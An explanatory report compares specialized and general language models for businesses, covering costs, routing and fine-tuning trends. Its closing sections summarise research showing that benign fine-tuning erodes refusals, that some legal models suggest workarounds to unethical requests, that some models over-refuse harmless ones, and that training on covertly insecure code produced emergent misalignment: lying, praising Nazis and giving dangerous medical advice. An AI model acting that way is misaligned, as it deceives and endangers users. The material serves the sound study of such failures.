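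Less is known about two of Forrester's other examples. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, post-trained Tenet with legal expert data. The insurer Travelers announced TravelersLLM to support research and analysis in underwriting (deciding which risks to insure and at what price). Forrester describes this whole group as built on open-weight models, but it doesn't name the base model or give test results for Tenet or TravelersLLM. The group also includes Indus, which Tech Mahindra tuned for Hindi. A Hindi model may handle as many kinds of task as its base model, so Indus could reasonably count as a general model.

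Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and built it on Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026), another Chinese report on Menlo's findings. The article also names Airbnb and DoorDash as users of Chinese models, but firms can use a model without retraining it. Its main finding, that Chinese models receive 89% of what US enterprises spend on open-source models, doesn't separate use from retraining either. Kimi receives 61% of this spending, but some of the money pays for Kimi as Moonshot released it.

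Spending may be a poor measure of which models firms retrain, because a firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines may pay the model's developer nothing. Menlo estimates that Qwen receives only 3% of open-source spending, yet both versions of Thomson were reportedly built from Qwen models.

Other companies have given up on building general models. Forrester reports that Databricks stopped work on its model DBRX because the costs stayed too high, that ServiceNow stopped updating its own model and now supports models from other providers, and that Cohere is shifting toward more specific models. Forrester interprets these changes as a shift from general models to specialized ones. That fits Cohere, but ServiceNow's decision, as Forrester describes it, is a move from building models to buying them, which would reduce the number of firms that train models without adding any specialized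 ones.

### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

While Menlo found a rise in post-training, OpenAI was closing the service through which many firms had first tried it. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told customers that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so it sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The article also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss argues that a small elite, including Cursor, trains models more than ever, while everyone else now works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Arize and Tessl, which published the article, both sell products for that kind of work. Still, the argument fits fairly well with Menlo's finding that 90% of AI developers don't post-train at all.

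OpenAI's decision and the rise Menlo reported are compatible if firms have moved their training to open-weight models or to other closed ones. As of May 2026, customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's. But neither OpenAI nor Menlo has published figures that show how many firms moved.

OpenAI has also been retiring models that customers had fine-tuned. It set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models, because it was retiring their base models. It recommended general models as replacements. For GPT-4.1 nano, it suggested GPT-5.4 nano, which it has since scheduled for retirement on April 1, 2027.

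The next round of retirements will remove most of what is left. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on January 6, the last day for new fine-tuning jobs, will be able to use it for about eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to sell the customer dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

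A customer can't avoid this by choosing a newer base model, according to a post in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The post says that OpenAI offered ordinary fine-tuning only for the GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. If that is right, almost no self-serve fine-tuned OpenAI language model will still run on OpenAI's standard service by mid-January.

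Some customers have more time to fine-tune if a different company hosts their models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February 2026 post on Microsoft's blog, said that current customers of Microsoft's cloud could keep training those two models. Microsoft had already promised to keep running fine-tuned models for a time after the base models retire. The post adds that hundreds of customers have sent trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models, which again suggests that serious fine-tuning is concentrated in a small number of firms.

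A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model faces no shutdown date of this kind, because it can keep a copy of the weights. It may still want to retrain when better base models appear, as Thomson Reuters has done repeatedly.

OpenAI still offers specialized models, but it now trains them itself. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the releases of GPT-6 Rosalind, for biological research, on October 30, 2026, and GPT-6 Cyber, for finding and fixing security flaws, on November 5. Rosalind is available only to organizations that OpenAI has approved, and Cyber also requires customers to complete a special setup. A drug company that uses Rosalind is using a specialized model it didn't train, so Menlo's 10% wouldn't include it.

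### Gartner's forecast

In April 2025, Gartner predicted that by 2027 organizations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose large language models, measured by "usage volume". The small models would then account for at least 75% of the combined use. Even with 2027 a few weeks away, the forecast is hard to test because Gartner gave neither a unit of usage nor a starting level, and the result depends heavily on the unit.

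Take the bank from the earlier example, whose small classifier sorts a million 30-token messages a month, and suppose that it also runs an agent built on a general model, which makes 10,000 requests a month. At OpenRouter's October average of 86,200 tokens per agent request, the two compare like this:

| Measure | Classifier | General agent | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Classifier, 100 to 1 |
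| Tokens | 30 million | 862 million | Agent, about 29 to 1 |

The same bank's usage would fit Gartner's forecast by one measure of traffic and contradict it by the other. Counting models instead of traffic would produce a tie, since the bank uses one model of each kind.

The definition of a task-specific model is just as problematic, because Gartner counts retrieval as well as fine-tuning as a way to create one. By that standard, a bank that connects Claude to its mortgage policies has created a task-specific model, and a large share of business use might qualify. If only models with changed weights count, the share is surely much smaller. The forecast also covers only small models, which excludes Claude with a document search.

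The gateway data doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't separate specialized models from general ones. The kind of model can't be inferred from the kind of work either, because general models can also do the sort of job that firms have long given to small classifiers. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released a service that uses GPT-6 Luna, a general model, to return answers in a fixed form for other software to act on.

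The forecast looks very unlikely if use is measured in tokens. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. If nearly all of them went to general models, specialized models would need to process about 750 trillion tokens a week elsewhere to handle three times as many as this one gateway. At 30 tokens a message, that would be 25 trillion messages a week, or about 3,000 for every person on Earth. Specialized models that do long agent tasks, like Cursor's, could use tokens far faster than classifiers do, but few firms have built such models.

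The forecast could already be true by number of requests, and it might have been true when Gartner made it. Fraud-scoring models and similar predictive models are small and do a single task, and a bank may run one on every card payment. Gartner's wording could cover all AI models, including these, or only language models.

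## Why does a firm choose one kind over the other?

Fraud scoring suits a specialized model because a bank does the same narrow job millions of times. The choice is less clear for most other jobs. To be the better choice, a specialized model has to do the job about as well as a general one, cost less per task, and keep that advantage long enough to justify the work of making it. Recent comparisons suggest that specialized models often meet these conditions when the job is to sort text or extract facts from it. For work that takes several steps of reasoning, firms usually do better with a current general model.

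### Performance

A general model can outperform a specialized one even in the specialized model's own field. In 2023, BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg had trained on a mixture of financial and general text, clearly beat earlier models on financial tasks. The same year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4, used with prompting alone. GPT-4 did better on four of the five tests for which both had scores. On ConvFinQA, a series of questions about figures in financial reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT did better only at picking out the names of people, places and organizations in financial agreements.

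Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater size may explain its lead, so the comparison doesn't show that financial training was useless. In fact, much narrower models beat both. BERT, a small language model that researchers had fine-tuned to classify commodity headlines, scored 95 out of 100, against 86 for GPT-4 and 82 for BloombergGPT. At finding names, an older statistical method trained on similar agreements scored 83, while neither large model passed 61. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.)

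On medical exam questions, a general model outscored a specialized one after its prompt was improved. Google's Med-PaLM 2, fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five worked examples in its prompt. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights. For each exam question, their software found the five most similar practice questions and put them in the prompt, along with explanations GPT-4 had written. It then asked the question five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. All the researchers worked at Microsoft except one, who worked at OpenAI, so they had an interest in the result. They also warned that exam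 scores don't establish how well a model would work with patients.

Newer medical comparisons are less one-sided. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, and general models from Google and OpenAI scored highest. But on questions with checkable answers, five of the six medical models beat the general models they were made from. These gains can be short-lived. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, beat its base model but scored just below Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of similar size. Baichuan-M2 still led on open-ended questions.

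Fine-tuning seems to add knowledge and habits more than reasoning ability. *BizCompass* (2026) found that training a model on financial examples substantially improved its answers to multiple-choice questions but barely helped with questions about tables. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in financial documents. A finance model with 7 billion parameters did better than its base model but scored only 16 overall, while GPT-4o scored between 38 and 52 on two of the three kinds of error. The paper concludes that the base model largely determines how well a fine-tuned model can perform. Fine-tuning can even make a model worse at tasks in its specialty. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of Llama understood medical jargon less well than the general version.

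Retrieval can supply some of the knowledge that fine-tuning adds. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on drawing conclusions from sets of medical studies. The medical model MedGemma did better than Gemma, its general counterpart, when both had to rely on memory, but the difference was not statistically significant when both received the source material. For the bank's assistant, this suggests trying a search of the current mortgage policy before training a model to remember it.

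Specialized models look more promising for extracting facts. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, tested Olava Extract, a model fine-tuned with LoRA to find 26 kinds of information in contracts, such as the parties and the notice period. It scored higher overall than five general models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But the researchers work for Onit, which makes Olava, and they tested only 24 contracts. By their figures, Olava found about seven more of the 508 correct answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 found about 14 more than Olava but also gave more wrong answers. The general models received no worked examples, whereas Olava had trained on nearly 90,000 labels in the required format, written by another general model.

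Many of the widest margins in favor of specialized models come from comparisons with old general models. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), from Amazon Web Services, reports that a fine-tuned model with only 350 million parameters passed three times as many tool-use tests as ChatGPT. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), Mathur, Popuri and colleagues at Walmart sorted survey comments into 16 categories with a fine-tuned relative of BERT, which easily beat GPT-3.5. Neither result is much evidence of how the small models would do against GPT-6.

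| Task | Specialized model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting contract terms (Lincoln and colleagues) | Olava Extract: F1 84.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: F1 82.0 |
| Sorting survey comments (Mathur and colleagues) | Fine-tuned RoBERTa: F1 96 | GPT-3.5: F1 83 |
| Using software tools (*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*) | Fine-tuned OPT-350M: 77.6% passed | ChatGPT: 26.0% passed |
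| Checkable medical questions (Warner and colleagues) | Baichuan-M3: 0.598 win rate | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.663 win rate |
| Open-ended medical questions (Warner and colleagues) | Baichuan-M3: 0.568 win rate | GPT-5.2: 0.639 win rate |

A firm may also be able to get the savings of a small model without specializing it. In *AgentFloor* (2026), a test of tool use, an unmodified Gemma model with 26 billion parameters completed about 60% of tasks, roughly the same as GPT-5. Each success cost $0.0022 with Gemma on a desktop Mac and $0.0327 with GPT-5, a difference of about 15 times. The difference fell to about three times when Gemma ran on a rented cloud processor. These savings come from size and hosting rather than specialization, so a fine-tuned model has to beat a small unmodified model as well as a large one.

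### The break-even point

Suppose that a specialized model does the job well enough. It costs money to make, and each task then costs less than it would on a general model. The firm breaks even when

tasks needed = fixed cost of specializing ÷ (cost per task on the general model − cost per task on the specialized model)

As an illustration, take a fixed cost of $300,000, a general model that costs 2 cents per task and a specialized one that costs half a cent:

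$300,000 ÷ ($0.020 − $0.005) = 20 million tasks

How long the firm can use the model matters as much as the total number of tasks. If the firm expects to use the model for two years, it needs about 830,000 tasks a month to break even. If a better general model makes it outdated after six months, the firm needs 3.3 million a month. The bank that sorts a million customer messages a month would take 20 months to break even.

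Six months is a plausible lifespan for a specialized model in some fields. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which presents a family of specialized finance models, reports that earlier ones often became obsolete shortly after a new generation of general models appeared. But a model keeps working after a better one comes out. If the bank's classifier already recognizes nearly every message about a lost card, the bank has little reason to replace it.

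Changes in price and in who pays for the training move the break-even point a long way:

| Case | Tasks needed | Tasks per month over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20 million | 3.3 million |
| General model's cost falls by 20% | 27.3 million | 4.5 million |
| General model's cost falls by half | 60 million | 10 million |
| Both models' costs fall by half | 40 million | 6.7 million |
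| Forty firms share the fixed cost | 500,000 each | 83,000 each |

The last row helps explain why a bank might use a vendor's specialized model even if it would never train its own. Backbase can spread the cost of FinRAG-12B over more than 40 institutions.

Computing time is often a small part of the fixed cost. At these prices, the savings on 120,000 tasks would cover the $1,800 that Backbase spent on processors for FinRAG-12B. Most of the $300,000 in the example would therefore go to people who prepare the training data, compare the results with those of a general model and set up the hosting. The firm also needs people afterwards to maintain the model and check that it still works when customers start asking different questions.

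The cost per task is just as easy to get wrong. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use, because some models write far more tokens per answer. Warner and colleagues found that GLM-4.7, the best open-weight model in their tests, used more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2. They estimated that GLM-4.7 cost more per question than the most economical closed models.

A firm that runs its own model also has to keep the machine busy. Lincoln and colleagues estimated that Olava cost $0.018 per contract when it processed all 24 contracts together and $0.147 when it processed them one at a time. They used two graphics processors at $4.01 an hour each, but their totals include the price of only one. With both included, the costs are about $0.036 and $0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.187 per contract, so Olava would be much cheaper for a law firm with a large backlog of old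 contracts to read. For a firm that reads each contract when a client sends it, Olava could cost more than Gemini and never break even.

### Sending on only the hard cases

A firm doesn't have to choose one model for everything. It can let the small model try every task and pass on a share, e, to the large one. The expected cost per task is then

small model's cost + e × large model's cost

With the same prices and e = 0.2, this comes to $0.005 + 0.2 × $0.020 = $0.009, less than half the $0.020 for sending everything to the large model. At these prices, the arrangement saves money as long as the small model passes fewer than three in four tasks to the large one.

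Routing saves less than having the specialized model handle everything, so a firm that spends $300,000 on specializing would now need about 27 million tasks to recover that cost. If the small model is an unmodified general one, the firm has no training cost to recover. Routing therefore gives firms a reason to use some small models, but only sometimes a reason to fine-tune them.

The formula leaves out the cost of detecting when the small model has failed. A check that costs $0.003 per task raises the total to $0.012. If the firm instead uses the large model to redo every task as a check, the total is $0.029, which is more than using the large model alone.

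Unnoticed errors can cost more than running either model. Suppose the bank spends $1 of staff time correcting each wrong answer, and routing lets through one more wrong answer per 100 tasks than the large model would. That adds a cent per task, which cancels nearly all of the 1.1-cent saving. A classifier's confidence score helps flag doubtful labels, but a fluent wrong answer about a prepayment penalty is much harder to catch.

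Mathur and colleagues combined a small classifier with GPT-3.5 in this way and scored 97.5, better than either model alone, at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) tried a related approach on a banking benchmark, adapting the prompt to each model and, in one configuration, sending difficult situations to a larger one. The experiment's costs leave out developers' time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

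Cheap combinations of models can also make many more mistakes. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) tested dozens of pairs in which one model answered and the other criticized the answer. The best pair, Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the critic, was right 98.8% of the time and cost $6.19. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, with an old Claude model as the critic, was right 93.4% of the time and cost $0.15. The cheaper pair cost about a fortieth as much but made more than five times as many errors. A firm might accept that error rate for tagging survey comments but not for moving customers' money.

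### Many specialists or one generalist

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, makes the best-known case for small models in agents. It observes that an agent uses only a narrow part of what its model can do. At most steps, the agent fills in a form for a tool, classifies a request or summarizes one type of document, and other software expects the result in a fixed format. The paper argues that a small model, defined as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device, can learn such a step from 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The agent produces suitable examples as it works, so a firm can log the large model's calls, remove personal data, group similar requests and fine-tune a small model for each group. A large model remains available for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

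According to the paper, a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper also estimates that small specialized models could reliably handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. The estimates for the agents are the authors' judgments based on what the calls involve, and the paper doesn't report replacing the calls and measuring the results.

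The paper also considers two objections. The first is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. The paper replies that fine-tuning can close the gap on a narrow task, and that agents break difficult problems into simple steps anyway. The second is that a provider of one general model can keep its machines busy, while a firm with ten specialized models has to run ten services and employ people to maintain them. The paper accepts that this could outweigh the savings in some cases, and Olava's costs suggest that this is correct.

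Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice about how to divide an agent's work. Many large companies had built a coordinator with a separate "subagent" for each department or type of problem. Anthropic compared designs across several customers' systems and found that a single agent with "skills" (instructions it loads only when needed) frequently gave better results, often faster and at lower cost. One customer measured about twice the speed of its previous design, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026). Agents hand work to each other as summaries, which can lose details. Each team also tends to improve its own subagent while nobody measures the overall result.

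Anthropic still recommends subagents for jobs that can run in parallel, and when one agent has so much text or so many tools that it performs worse. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, so its evidence is hard to check.

The two arguments overlap less than they seem to. Anthropic's subagents differ in their instructions and tools, but all of them can run on the same unmodified Claude model, so its comparison doesn't test fine-tuned models. It does weaken one step in the Nvidia argument, the claim that firms can split up an agent's work without losing much. Both arguments could hold for the bank. A small classifier can sort incoming messages, since that takes one step and produces a label, while a single general agent handles a mortgage dispute from start to finish.

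Each company also has a financial interest in which kind of model firms choose. Anthropic charges for the use of general models, so a customer that moves half its calls to its own small model pays Anthropic less. Nvidia sells the processors that run models of every size, but it gains if thousands of firms buy hardware to train and host their own. It also makes small models, and the paper cites some of them as evidence. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that Nvidia bought Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for nearly $13 billion in September 2026. The paper came out more than a year before the purchase and describes its views as the authors' own.

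### The cost of switching

A gateway lets a firm switch models by changing one line of code, but that change alone doesn't make the new model work well in the old application. In October 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system over the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% said the change took almost no effort.

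At 45% of the companies that switched models, the new model performed worse, and the company had to rework the application or go back to the old model. Engineers write prompts and tests to suit one model's behavior, and a replacement may behave differently even if it is better overall. The survey didn't ask why companies switched or whether the new models were specialized.

These weeks add to the fixed cost of switching models. If two engineers each spend five weeks on the switch at $4,000 a week, the firm must run another 2.7 million tasks at the earlier prices to recover the $40,000. A firm that already uses a general model therefore has a reason to keep it, even if a specialized one would be slightly cheaper.

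A firm with a fine-tuned model has to train again when it wants a newer base model. PayPal ran into this with an agent that helps shoppers find products. In internal testing, PayPal moved the agent to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it, which improved accuracy but not by enough. Ren Zhang, who leads AI products there, told VentureBeat that PayPal later decided to fine-tune less because the work takes a specialist team and starts over with every new model. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, still uses small tuned models to match people to jobs, a well-defined task that it repeats constantly. It sends open-ended work to larger models.

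### Data, speed, prices and suppliers

Some reasons firms give for specializing are really reasons to use open-weight or small models. Data control is the clearest example. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that regulated businesses such as banks and hospitals are among those most interested in open models because they need to keep data on local machines. An unmodified open-weight model such as Kimi, running on a bank's own computers, would meet that need just as well as a fine-tuned one.

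Data control can still lead to specialization indirectly. A firm that runs a model on its own limited hardware will want a small one, and small models tend to gain the most from fine-tuning. *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of turning questions into database queries, found that fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model from 36% correct to about 55%. It found fine-tuning largely unnecessary for Gemini 2.5, and possibly harmful.

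Speed is one reason to choose a small model, especially for simple jobs. Mathur and colleagues needed six hours to classify 10,000 comments with GPT-3.5 and 12 minutes with their own model. Where the model runs can matter too. Mills (2026) reports in *Bigger AI models aren't always better* that Calix, which sells technology to broadband companies, argues that narrow models should diagnose network faults close to the equipment that produces the data. Calix plans to release such models in 2027, so it has an interest in the argument. Small models aren't always faster, though. Olava took about 132 seconds per contract even when it handled one at a time, compared with 93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

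Falling prices for closed models push firms toward general models, because a specialized model then saves less money per task to repay its fixed cost. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% below the price of the version it replaced. In the example above, a similar cut raises the number of tasks needed to repay the fixed cost by more than a third. A firm that expects more cuts has a good reason to delay specializing, even if a specialized model would be cheaper today.

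Firms that worry about depending on a supplier lean the other way, though again mostly toward open-weight models. A developer can raise its prices, retire a model or start selling a competing product. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that the risk of a developer becoming a competitor is one reason open-weight models are attractive. The work-management software company Smartsheet mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon but is exploring open-weight ones, which its chief executive described as a hedge against volatile prices. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model depends instead on the few people who know how to retrain it.

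## Does a model stay safe after it is fine-tuned for a task?

A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model changes the same weights the developer adjusted during safety training. In most tests, the model then refuses fewer harmful requests, even when the training examples contain nothing harmful. But some models barely change, a few become safer, and others lose most of their refusals. The task alone is a poor predictor of the outcome.

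People can also strip out a model's safety training on purpose, but a well-meaning firm can weaken it without noticing.

### How harmless examples can weaken refusals

Suppose the bank trains its model on pairs of customer questions and good answers. Fine-tuning searches for weights θ that make the good answers as probable as possible, which means making this quantity small:

loss(θ) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ)

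Here uᵢ is a question in the training data and aᵢ is the answer the bank wants. Every term in the sum concerns banking, so a model that refuses to write a phishing email can have the same loss as one that writes it.

Fine-tuning a language model on a bank's data may alter its refusals, because its banking answers and its refusals depend on shared weights. An adjustment that makes the model more likely to answer a question about fees may also make it more likely to answer one about forging a payslip. During safety training, the developer's examples of refusal pushed the weights the other way, but the bank's data probably has no such examples to correct the change.

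Refusal behavior also seems to be fairly shallow. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) cites research that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer, where the model either apologizes or starts to help. If fine-tuning makes a helpful opening more likely, the rest of the answer tends to follow. Even when a fine-tuned model refuses less, it may still internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still tell from the model's internal activity whether a request is harmful.

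In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points in one run, as measured by an automated judge. Random changes of the same size to the weights had no detectable effect, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the increase. Training a model called Tiny Aya Global to summarize news also raised the rate, by 4.5 points, even though its summaries improved. A firm therefore can't assume that a model is still safe because it has become better at its task.

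### The first demonstration and newer models

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) first drew wide attention to how fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with helpful answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of replies that received a 5, before and after a single pass through the training data.

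| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safety worse, while extra passes through the data didn't always do so. After fine-tuning, models were consistently weaker in some categories than others, including malware, economic harm and fraud, which are a concern for a bank.

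Both models are now very old, but researchers keep finding the effect in newer ones. *SafeTune* (2026) compared 16 models that had undergone harmless LoRA training in various fields with their originals, and 15 of them refused less. The largest change was 64.5 percentage points. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 61% to 66% of harmful requests on three tests after ordinary LoRA training on general instructions.

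*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports the test closest to the bank's assistant. Researchers trained open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages. Strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits on average. They fell most when the messages still contained personal data, so firms have a safety reason as well as a privacy reason to remove it.

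Fine-tuning a model even for a narrow sorting task can make it less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral complied with more harmful requests after training on SST2, a set of sentences labeled by sentiment, and also after training on math problems or code.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. In some settings, compliance with harmful prompts rose fourfold, and the effect depended on both the training language and the test language. If a bank has customers in several countries, its model could pass a safety test in English but be much less safe in another language.

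Many of these studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which researchers can afford to retrain repeatedly. Their findings are a good guide to the small open-weight models that firms often fine-tune, but a weaker guide to a model the size of Kimi.

### Medicine, law and finance

Paramkusham's study found smaller losses in three fields where firms most want specialized models. Paramkusham fine-tuned three small models on medical exam questions, legal documents and financial text, then gave each one 200 harmful requests. TinyLlama had complied with all 200 before fine-tuning, so it had no refusals to lose. For the other two models, the share of requests they didn't refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was for Gemma-2 2B after medical training, from 3 requests in 200 to about 24. Legal training changed the share by less than 2 points.

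The main harm in that study was to truthfulness rather than refusals. Gemma's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 10% to 13% of its original value after medical and financial training, though Llama 3.2 1B's score rose slightly after legal and financial training. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) likewise reports that medical training improved medical answers but reduced truthfulness, and that training a model to write Python increased its stereotype bias. A bank that tested only for refusals could easily miss such changes.

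Finished specialized models often look considerably less safe than general ones. In *FinSafetyBench* (2026), the finance model XuanYuan complied with 34.78% of plain English requests for help with financial crime, while general models complied with almost none. In *TRIDENT* (2025), several law and finance models were the least safe of those tested. The legal models often treated an unethical request as a question from a client and suggested workarounds or litigation strategies. A lawyer's assistant learns to handle difficult questions in roughly the same way, so training for the specialty may itself teach a model the wrong response.

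But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because a specialized model may start from a base with little safety training. Cisco's *Fine Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* does compare models with their base. It tested three versions of Llama-2-7B that Microsoft had published for biomedicine, finance and law, and reports that fine-tuned variants were over 22 times more likely to give a harmful response. Cisco sells AI security products. A ratio like this can also sound more alarming than the change behind it. In Qi and colleagues' Llama result, the share of requests that got the worst score rose about 54-fold, from 0.3% to 16.1%, but the model still avoided that score on about five requests out of six.

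### Cases where safety held up

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that many fine-tuning experiments stop training at an arbitrary point, whereas a firm would normally keep training until the model did its job well. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models for five passes through several datasets and checked accuracy and safety after each pass. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes and decreased later. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average.

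They also found that an automated judge can misclassify nonsense as harmful. Some models had learned from multiple-choice questions to answer with a single letter, and they answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labeled many of these replies unsafe. The models had become useless for conversation, but a single-letter reply doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request such as committing fraud.

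Paramkusham's study also had a scoring problem. Its first version reported that Llama 3.2 1B complied with 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The corrected figure is 10%. The scoring software searched for refusals with straight apostrophes, so it missed those where the model wrote "I can't" with a curly one. It is hard to know how many other alarming results have a similar cause, but safety has dropped after fine-tuning under enough different scoring methods that measurement error can't account for all of it.

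Results for models published online are mixed. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found an average loss of 4.9 points on safety tests. Two of the eight are poor evidence of accidental safety loss, because one is the version from before Meta's instruction training and someone deliberately altered the other to refuse less. The remaining six lost 3.3 points on average. One gained 6.2 points, while another lost 14.2 even though its training data came from a content-safety dataset. The four models based on Qwen3-1.7B had no average loss of safety, but they did worse on harmless requests, which they refused too often.

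There is little sign that medical training makes models safer. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and told them to do harmful things, such as giving one patient another patient's medicine. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. The researchers also compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training.

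A model may be more likely to stay safe if it is fine-tuned for a task related to safety. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained to detect breaches of financial rules. Its scores at detecting other kinds of harmful content rose slightly, from about 79 to 81 for users' questions and from about 80 to 82 for models' answers. The training examples rewarded it for noticing bad requests, which a set of answers about mortgages would not do.

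### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger side effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained a security flaw that it didn't mention. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) prints an example in which the user wants a script that fetches alerts from approved web addresses. The answer's script checks the address, but so loosely that some unapproved addresses would pass.

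A model trained this way also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The training data contained none of this. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior that results from narrow training.

The rate depends a lot on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

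Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they trained the model on secure code. In the other, they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect. This suggests that the flawed code alone wasn't enough, and that it mattered whether the assistant was giving flawed code to a user who didn't expect it.

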